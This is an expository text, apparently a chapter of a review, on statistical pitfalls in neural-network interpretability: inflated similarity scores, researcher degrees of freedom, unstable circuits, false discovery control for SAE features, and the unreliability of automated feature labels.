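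They used 1,024 images with matching texts, 17 vision models and 12 language models, which makes 204 vision-language pairs. One of the scores was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two models using a table for each of how similar every item is to every other item, and measures how well the two tables agree on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model's width, the number of entries in its activations, inflates CKA. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so a wide model's table has large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues derive a baseline that grows in proportion to d/n when this ratio is small, where d is the width and n the number of items. For random activations that vary equally in all directions, CKA is about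 d/(n + d). In the study, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, for which this formula gives CKA values from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baselines are lower but still rise with width.

Depth inflates the scores as well. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so the deeper models have more opportunities for a high score by chance.

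Gröger and colleagues correct for width by shuffling the items in one model, so that each text is paired with a random image, and recalculating the similarity many times. They take as a threshold, τ, the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Here s is the original score. Suppose two narrow models have a similarity of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two wide models have a similarity of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 for the narrow pair and 0.14 for the wide pair, so calibration reverses their ranking.

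To correct for depth, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once, find the best score among all pairs of layers, and use these best scores to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then reporting the best result isn't enough, because choosing the best result inflates the score.

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score measures how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. By chance, two models would share 10/1,023, or about 1%, of these neighbours, regardless of their width. Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement about the distances between neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

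*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, directly or indirectly, and then counts the links that two models share. It uses Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best pair of layers, with 500 shuffles.

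All 204 pairs of models agreed significantly more than chance on both scores, and agreement generally increased with capability. When You and colleagues gave less weight to links whose lengths differed between the two models, agreement fell at both scales. Some of this fall is automatic, since the stricter score can only be lower. The upward trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative.

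The new score may be less global than it sounds, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the links therefore join nearest neighbours, which may be one reason the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Both studies still support the view that models increasingly agree on which items belong together but agree much less on how far apart the items are.

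Neither study determines why the models agree. Shuffling the items breaks every connection between two models, including any that comes from similar training data, so any of these connections could produce a score above the threshold.

The shuffles must also keep groups in the data intact, as Gröger and colleagues warn. Suppose an analyst has 100 sentences for each weekday and wants to know whether the days lie in calendar order. Shuffling the labels of all 700 sentences would mix the days together and could give a p-value far below 1/360, even though there are only seven days to order. The analyst should keep each day's sentences together and shuffle the seven day names.

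### Why beating a random network is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such false positives "a low bar", because an explanation can fail in four different ways:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the analyst hasn't corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the kind under consideration fits the network poorly.
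- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the analyst measures one thing and claims another, for example by treating a successful probe as evidence that the network computes the property.

The demonstration with the randomised BERT involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Standard statistical methods can deal with estimation error, and null comparisons can expose much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and better estimates of uncertainty don't solve it.

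It gives the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. An analyst who switches off B finds that the output still equals the input, and concludes that the network works through A. Another analyst switches off A and concludes that it works through B. Both explanations reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and are equally simple, so a preference for simpler explanations can't decide between them.

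A comparison with random networks wouldn't help either, since it can't favour A over B. The analysts have to intervene on the units one at a time. If they set only A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that the output depends only on B. In the same way, setting only B to 1 rules out the explanation that it depends only on A. This leaves the correct explanation, that either unit is enough.

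## Counting the choices the researcher could have made

A null comparison gives the right base rate only if it repeats the researcher's whole search, and researchers often don't know how large their search was. Someone who reports that weekdays form a ring at layer 12 might have reported layer 11 if the ring had been clearer there. The more such choices there are, the more likely one of them is to give a match even if the interpretation is false.

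### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. To show how much harm these choices can do, the researchers set out to support a conclusion that had to be false. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, then gave their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). The researchers got this result from genuine data by making flexible choices about what to collect, analyse and report.

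They also simulated 15,000 samples with no real effect, to see how often a researcher would find p < 0.05 anyway. Testing two outcome measures and their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Separately, adding participants when the first result wasn't significant raised it to 7.7%, flexibility in controlling for gender to 11.7%, and the freedom to drop one of three conditions to 12.6%. With all four combined, 60.7% of the samples gave a false positive.

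Someone looking for a ring of weekdays has at least seven choices:

- the layer
- the token, such as the day's name or the last word of the sentence
- the pooling, meaning whether to use one token's activation or average over several
- the pair of principal components to plot
- the word list, which might include "Mon" or "weekend"
- the similarity measure, such as cosine similarity or ordinary distance
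- the human category system to compare the result with

If each of the seven choices has only two options, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible analyses. Some choices have many more options. For example, a researcher plotting two of the first five principal components can pick from ten pairs. If the match depends on feature labels, the researcher also chooses the model that writes and scores them.

The problem is hard to notice because most of the options are reasonable. Simmons and colleagues found that, across about 30 psychology articles, some researchers discarded the fastest 2.5% of reaction times as "too fast", while others discarded those below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. A researcher can sincerely defend any of these rules, including whichever one happens to give a significant result.

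This problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. They think the second case is much more common. In their notation, the researcher computes a test statistic T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices of analysis. Because φ depends on y, the p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

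For example, an analyst might plot the second and third components, see the days of the week in a ring, and test whether their order could be due to chance. If the days had formed two groups, the analyst might have tested whether the groups were weekdays and weekends. Either result would support the hypothesis that the network represents the week, so the probability of finding support by chance is higher than the p-value of either test. This is true even if the analyst ran only one test and had the hypothesis before seeing the plot.

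A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, so anyone who reports one has to consider what they would have done with those data. Researchers can therefore be criticised for analyses they never ran, though Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair.

### The arithmetic of multiple looks

Suppose each analysis has a 5% chance of giving a match when the interpretation is false. The probability that 20 independent analyses all fail to give one is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one false match is therefore the same as in Mayo's example of the study that compared children on 20 factors:

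1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a true interpretation would produce the match with probability 0.8, a single planned analysis has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16, which raises a prior probability of 0.2 to 0.8. With 20 analyses, the ratio is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even if a true interpretation is certain to produce a match in at least one of them. The same prior then rises to only 0.28.

This calculation assumes that the analyses are independent, which they rarely are. Three independent tests would have a false-positive rate of 14.3%, but Simmons and colleagues found a rate of 9.5% when testing two outcome measures and their average. The two measures had a correlation of 0.5, so tests on them tended to succeed or fail together.

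Neighbouring layers of a network usually have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the activation it receives. If the months happen to form a ring at one layer, they will probably form one at the next. The false-match rate across 20 layers of a real network therefore falls somewhere between 5%, the rate if all the layers had identical activations, and 64%, the rate if they were independent.

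The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this similarity, so it can be much too strict. A permutation test on the best layer does, because it applies each shuffle to all the layers at once. If the layers are similar, their shuffled scores rise and fall together, so picking the highest raises the score only a little.

Suppose the ring of months scores highest at layer 12, where it scores 0.70. Layer 12 reaches that score in 10 of 1,000 shuffles, and at least one of the 20 layers reaches it in 60. The p-value for layer 12 alone would be 11/1,001, or 0.011, and the Bonferroni correction would multiply this by 20 to give 0.22. A permutation test on the highest score across all layers gives 61/1,001, or 0.061, which is the fair figure for someone who searched all 20.

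The analyst can include component pairs and similarity measures in the same way, by searching through all of them in every shuffle. But the test corrects only for the choices the analyst includes, not for a word list somebody abandoned months earlier or a test the analyst would have run on different data.

### How much the results depend on the settings

These choices matter because, for emotion concepts, reasonable settings often give different results. Researchers find an "emotion vector" by averaging a model's activations over texts about one emotion. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for 20 emotions in nine models. In the generation method, the model writes ten stories for each emotion, and the researcher takes the activation halfway through each story. In the comprehension method, the model reads three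 prepared passages, and the researcher takes the activation at the last token.

Jeong measured how distinct the emotions were by the average cosine similarity between their vectors, where lower means more distinct. The generation method gave more distinct vectors than the comprehension method in all seven model versions that allowed a comparison. In SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, generation scored 0.357 and comprehension 0.665. The choice of layer mattered even more. In the same model, the score was 0.960 a quarter of the way through, 0.357 halfway, 0.407 at three-quarters, and 0.930 at the last layer.

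The evidence that generation is the better method is weaker than it looks. Jeong tested the difference for significance in only one model, by leaving out one text at a time and comparing the ten resulting scores for generation with the three for comprehension. The p-value of 0.007 is the smallest this test can give for ten values against three, and the scores aren't independent because they come from overlapping sets of texts. Distinct vectors also aren't necessarily correct, since random directions would have an average similarity near zero and so would score better than both methods.

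In a second paper, Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found that some of the apparent effect of the method could come from numerical precision. To save memory, the first study had run its two largest models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. A comparison of their generation vectors with 16-bit comprehension vectors therefore changed two things at once. To separate the two, Jeong listed the similarity of every pair of emotions under each set-up and calculated the rank correlation between the lists, which is 1 if they put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated:

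| What differs between the two set-ups | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation or comprehension, both at 16 bits | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 8 or 16 bits, both with generation | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Both method and precision | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Eight settings within the generation method | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In Mistral, agreement was higher when both method and precision differed than when only one of them did, so we can't infer the effect of either from the combined comparison.

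The eight settings in the last row include the number of stories, the token position, the layer, and whether the model always chooses the most likely next word. Changing them together left almost no agreement, so two studies could both use "generation-based extraction" and find unrelated arrangements of the same emotions. Nobody knows which settings are responsible. The paper also describes the precision of one set-up inconsistently, so some of the disagreement may come from precision.

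When Jeong used the same comprehension procedure for every model, the instruction-tuned models from five families agreed well, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong also had to choose a layer here, but picked the one where each model's emotions were most distinct instead of the one that agreed best with other models, so the search is less likely to have inflated the agreement. However, all the models read the same passages, and some of the agreement may reflect similarities among those passages.

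Circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task, are also sensitive to small changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits in three language models, using three simple tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

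To see how much the choice of prompts mattered, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each sample. The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

Changes to the method could have a much larger effect. One task required Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues switched from summing scores across prompts to taking their median, and also changed what they replaced activations with when testing a connection. One version of the method found a circuit with 10 connections and the other found one with 28. Their overlap was 0.086, which means they shared only three connections. The circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well,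 so there was little reason to prefer either on performance.

Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 exactly, rather than approximating it as usual, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. They recommend that researchers report the overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, which is well above the average in their own experiment.

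### Held-out data, preregistration and reporting every variant

The simplest remedy is to search in one set of data and test in another. An analyst can try any number of layers and component pairs on the weekdays, write down the best combination, and test it once on the months. If that test has a 5% false-match rate, the rate stays at 5% no matter how long the search was.

The main drawback of holding out data is that less remains for the search, which is a serious problem when there are only seven days. Splitting the sentences in half doesn't help much, because both halves concern the same seven days. Testing on a second model avoids this problem, but that model will have learned from similar text. Held-out data also lose their value with use. If the months fail the test and the analyst adjusts the method and tries them again, the months have become part of the search.

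Preregistration leaves all the data available but restricts what the researcher may do with them. It is standard in medicine, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov has more than half a million entries. A preregistered plan is harder to trust in interpretability. A drug trial's data don't exist when the researchers register it, but anyone can download an open model, look for the ring, and then register a plan to look for it. A plan registered before the model is released would be more convincing.

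A third option, called multiverse analysis, is to run every defensible analysis and report all the results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined this with preregistration in a study of how GPT-2 identifies who received something. Mahale committed to seven kinds of choice, drew each option from a published implementation, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main experiment. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved.

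Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, that the behaviour is in the early layers, came from 41% of the circuits, and the next most common, that it is in the late layers, came from 28%. A researcher who had run only one of these analyses could have published either conclusion in good faith. The study covers only one model and one task, so the figures may be quite different for other models and tasks.

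Mahale's results also show that a complete report can mislead. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed less often than the random ones (27% against 42%). Across all sizes together, the real circuits disagreed more often than random circuits of the same sizes (73% against 68%), which makes the search look worse than guessing. This happened because very large random circuits include every component and so always lead to the same statement.

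Researchers also choose which variants to list. According to *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a large number of alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. For example, if a ring exists only in the middle third of a network, it will be absent from most variants in an analysis of all layers. Researchers may also fail to list the choices that matter most. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which many teams answered the same research question. The choices that the organisers identified left 95.2% of the variation in the results unexplained.

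Disclosure takes less work than any of these. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to list every variable and condition, and suggest starting the list with the word "only". "We examined only layers 10, 12 and 14" takes one line, and a reader can use it to work out a corrected false-match rate. Simmons and colleagues also ask reviewers to tolerate imperfect results, since demanding perfect ones encourages researchers to leave things out.

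### Knockoffs for SAE features

The problem is different with an SAE, because the analyst often wants a list of features instead of a single match. Testing 32,768 features for a connection with some property at the 5% level would give about 1,638 false discoveries if none of the features were connected to it. A correction strict enough to prevent any false discovery would also miss many real ones. A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries in the list.

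Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for sentiment features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity from an SAE with 32,768 and used a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The analyst generates it at random, without using the sentiment labels, so that it has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. Any connection between the knockoff and sentiment therefore comes only through the real features. If the original adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other features provide, it should predict sentiment no better than its knockoff.

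Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together. If β is the weight the classifier gives to a feature and β′ the weight it gives to the knockoff, the feature's score is:

W = |β| − |β′|

For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. The analyst chooses the smallest t for which

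(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and keeps the features with W ≥ t. In this case t was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 can have had a score of −0.158 or lower, because 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

The method Enkhbayar uses limits the average share of false discoveries to 10% over many repetitions, but any particular list may contain more. It therefore doesn't guarantee the statement Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The limit also requires the analyst to know how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar assumed a normal distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero, so the true average could be higher than 10%.

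"False" also has a narrow meaning here. A discovery is false if the feature does not help predict the sentiment label once the other 511 features are known. A true discovery's written description may still be wrong, and the network may not use the feature. The test may also have missed weak connections, so the result does not establish Enkhbayar's suggestion that the other 383 features are noise. The guarantee covers a single run of the procedure, so someone who ran it on 20 layers and published the most attractive list would need a further correction.

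### Whether exploration needs these restrictions

Some interpretability researchers think that rules like these suit mature sciences better than their own. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that nobody yet knows which quantities in a neural network are worth measuring, so careful statistics about the wrong quantity can give a false impression of rigour. They mention that one change to their method for finding features looked promising in summary statistics, until they inspected the features and realised that the statistics were misleading.

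They look for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a measurement artefact, rather than for statistical significance. Their example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope in the seventeenth century. Hooke's drawings would show something real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them.

If a pattern is improbable enough, chance remains an unlikely explanation even when the researcher could have looked in many places. Twelve months arranged at random around a ring fall into calendar order about once in 20 million tries, so a researcher who examined 1,000 independent plots would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding such a ring by luck. Gelman and Loken similarly say that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and little measurement error. A ring of the seven days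 of the week, or a match between two small numbers, is much too likely to occur by chance for this reasoning to apply.

Even a complex pattern can have other sources, though, and Olah and Jermyn say that researchers must consider each of them before relying on the signal of structure. Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. These maps can look highly structured, but much of the structure comes from the image itself. The ring of months has the same weakness, because its order could come from the training text.

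Exploration can also become an informal kind of supervision. Researchers value SAEs partly because training them requires no labels for the features. But if the features don't match what researchers expect, they may change the sparsity setting or the training data and retrain until the features do. Their judgement has then influenced the result much as labels would have. The final features may be complex and far from random, but their agreement with the researchers' expectations is weak evidence, because the researchers would have kept trying until the features matched.

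This is a reason to record the abandoned versions, not to stop exploring. It also makes unexpected details more valuable than expected ones. If researchers had adjusted an analysis until seven weekdays appeared in a ring, the seven points would be weak evidence. An eighth point for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, like the one Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B, would be better evidence if nobody had been trying to produce it.

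## What the labels on SAE features show

Researchers' expectations can also influence an analysis through the labels. A match based on labels, such as seven features labeled as the seven days of the week, is only as reliable as the procedure that produced the labels.

### How a feature gets its label

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active and asked for a short description of its core concept. The descriptions were phrases such as "math expressions".

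They then tested each description on 100 passages. The feature was active at varying strengths on 50 of them and inactive on the other 50, which they chose at random. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and guessed which passages activated the feature. The score was the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

Researchers call this kind of test detection. In fuzzing, they mark some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on them. In simulation, an older test that takes more compute, the model uses the label to predict how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

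None of these tests involves the network's output, so a label can score well even if the feature has no effect on what the network does.

### Where a familiar category can slip in

The labeller reads only the strongest examples. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand will be active 100,000 times in 100 million tokens, and the 15 strongest cases may be quite unlike the rest.

Asking for a core concept also assumes there is one. A labeller can usually find a phrase that covers 15 passages, and it will name a concept the labeller already knows. If the passages mention Mondays, Fridays and deadlines, both "days of the week" and "work schedules" fit, and someone looking for weekdays will tend to prefer the first.

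In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt checked the labels of some public SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature with a label about coffee behaved as its label described. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences increasingly related to coffee.

A feature in a later layer, also labelled as referring to coffee, activated on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature activated on other words containing "mor", and a feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also activated on a photographer's exposure settings.

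A labeller working from the strongest examples can easily make these mistakes, since "coffee" is presumably much more common than "coffin" in the sampled text. The researchers picked their examples by hand and don't present them as representative, so we can't use the study to estimate how many labels are wrong. The examples do show that a label can name a concept when the feature actually responds to a string of letters.

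### Precision and sensitivity

The coffin example is a failure of precision, the share of a feature's activating passages that fit its label. A label can also fail on sensitivity, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. The usual procedure detects low precision much better than low sensitivity.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 mention a day of the week. A feature labelled "days of the week" is active on 100 passages, and 95 of them mention a day. Then:

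precision = 95/100 = 0.95

sensitivity = 95/1,000 = 0.095

Anyone who reads the passages that activate the feature will find the label excellent, although the feature misses more than 90% of the passages about weekdays. The detection score will also be high despite these misses, at 0.97. On 50 active passages, a judge who follows the label will be right about 47.5 times on average. Of 50 random inactive passages, fewer than one will mention a day, so the judge will be right about 49.5 times.

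If the researcher instead chose 50 inactive passages that all mention a day, the judge would get every one of them wrong and the score would fall to about 0.48. Another option is to report the F1 score, which is high only if both precision and sensitivity are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

For this feature it is 0.17.

Feature absorption causes this kind of failure. For example, the direction for words starting with S was inactive on "short". Such failures matter for structural matches because the network must also process the other 905 passages about weekdays. If other features represent the days in those passages, the analyst has miscounted the weekday features, however accurate the label is.

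### The same scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether labels would score worse if the network had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, an open family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model:

- the model as it was before training
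- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the originals in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise. They replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers at each occurrence, so two occurrences of "Monday" had unrelated embeddings.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, and an earlier Anthropic study had separated trained one-layer networks from random ones. The scores therefore fail to distinguish trained from random networks at the sizes researchers usually want to explain, though not in every model.

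The labels from the random networks may well be correct, because an SAE, like a probe, can pick up the consistent pattern that a random network produces for each word. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's activity that fall on each token. A feature active only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on all seven days has an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise, because most features were active on only one or a few tokens.

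Finding seven features, each active on the name of one day, is almost no evidence that the network has learned about the week, because an SAE trained on a random network would probably find the same seven. It would be less likely to find a single feature that is active on all the days but not on months or other capitalised words.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose simulation had shown that an SAE can miss almost all the true features, randomised the SAE instead of the network. Researchers call the weights that detect features the encoder and those that hold the directions the decoder. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

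- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use them.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the patterns that activate each direction are random and never change. The SAE learns the directions and how strong a pattern must be to count.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

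Besides scoring labels, they used two common tests. In sparse probing, the researcher picks the feature whose average activity differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier on that feature alone. In causal editing, the researcher takes a sentence about Paris and replaces some of its feature values with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

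Restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the label and causal editing scores come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds because training can still put a lot of information into its directions. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

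The strictly frozen versions did worse in causal editing, with scores between 0.57 and 0.63. They did better in sparse probing, where guessing would score 0.50. The frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the ordinary SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active and the other two versions learn this freely. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, so training does improve the labels. But if the sample was typical, about 22,000 of the dictionary's 73,728 features have passable labels despite random activation patterns, which gives someone looking for seven features that fit a theory many to choose from.

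An early post, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reported that SAE features got better label scores than random directions. It also noted that SAEs ignore weak activity, which removes much of the noise and might make any direction easier to label. With this advantage removed, SAE features still seemed clearly better than random directions. The two results are compatible, since a method can beat random directions on average even if its label scores are a poor test of any one feature.

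### Features for reasoning

Labels for abstract concepts are especially hard to check, because those concepts usually appear alongside particular words. When a language model reasons step by step, it often writes "wait", "but" and "let". A feature that is more active on such text could be responding to the reasoning or only to those words.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart. They compared 1,000 texts containing reasoning with 1,000 ordinary web texts and selected the 100 features whose activity differed most. Several earlier studies had found "reasoning features" this way. For each feature, they identified the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text.

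Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest effect among several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The large effects are more informative, because even a genuine reasoning feature might respond a little to "therefore".

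Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had passed. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to generate a hypothesis about what each feature responded to and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind, which tests precision, was text that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. It counted if it produced at least half of the feature's maximum activity on the reasoning texts. The second kind, which tests sensitivity, was the original reasoning in different words. It counted if the feature's activity fell below 5% of that maximum. They allowed Gemini up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

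None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The researchers classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else, such as the formal style of textbook problems or phrases like "I need to figure out".

This would be stronger evidence if we knew how often a correctly labelled feature passes the same ten-round test. If a feature for weekdays also failed, because Gemini found an odd phrase that activated it and a rewording that didn't, then the result of 0 out of 248 would be weak evidence about reasoning in particular. The test also covers only single features chosen by one method, and Ma and colleagues note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

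They offer a reason to expect this result. Suppose every reasoning text adds 1 unit along a fixed direction for "wait", and another unit that depends on the particular argument and is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 on each. Suppose also that the SAE's sparsity penalty subtracts 0.3 from every component and sets components smaller than 0.3 to zero. The "wait" component shrinks to 0.7, while the argument-dependent part loses more than 99.7% of its squared length. The SAE therefore still represents "wait" but discards nearly all the information about the argument, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions.

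### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

A label's score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published a study that measured how much. They repeatedly scored up to about 250 features in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, another open model, and changed one choice at a time. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation:

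ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time. It is about 0 if repeated scores for one feature differ as much as the scores of different features do, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers call anything under 0.5 poor. The figure for Pythia comes first in each pair:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
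|---|---|---|---|
| The text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random sample of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label hardly affects simulation or detection scores, but taking a new random sample of passages from the same collection changes the results greatly. On both measures, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. For Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

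Scores disagreed across text collections, even between two collections of general web text. Disagreement is easier to explain between Wikipedia and computer code, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on each. The ICC could also be near 0 with little noise if all the features had equally good labels, because there would be no differences in label quality to measure.

Average scores were much steadier. In Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four text collections. Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features, so their comparison isn't badly affected, even though fuzzing was the least reliable test overall. An argument based on seven weekday features is weaker because it depends on those seven labels. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random samples before relying on the scores.

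### Measures that untrained SAEs fail

Some measures do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) worked with the image models CLIP and DINOv2. Rather than written labels, they used photographs in which people had already marked attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the photographs with that attribute, and scored the match by F1. A set of features that missed most of the birds with spotted breasts would score badly.

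They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. If the matched features represent a spotted breast, they should switch on when the breast changes from plain to spotted, and the features for a plain breast should switch off. The score for this test is:

score = average change in the features for the added attribute − average change in the features for the removed attribute

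It was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs. The F1 score also dropped for the untrained SAE and the random activations, but less sharply.

Larger untrained SAEs matched the attributes better than smaller ones because they had more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionary sizes. Even after this correction, one type of SAE matched the bird attributes better as its dictionary grew, while its features responded less reliably to those attributes in the edited pictures.

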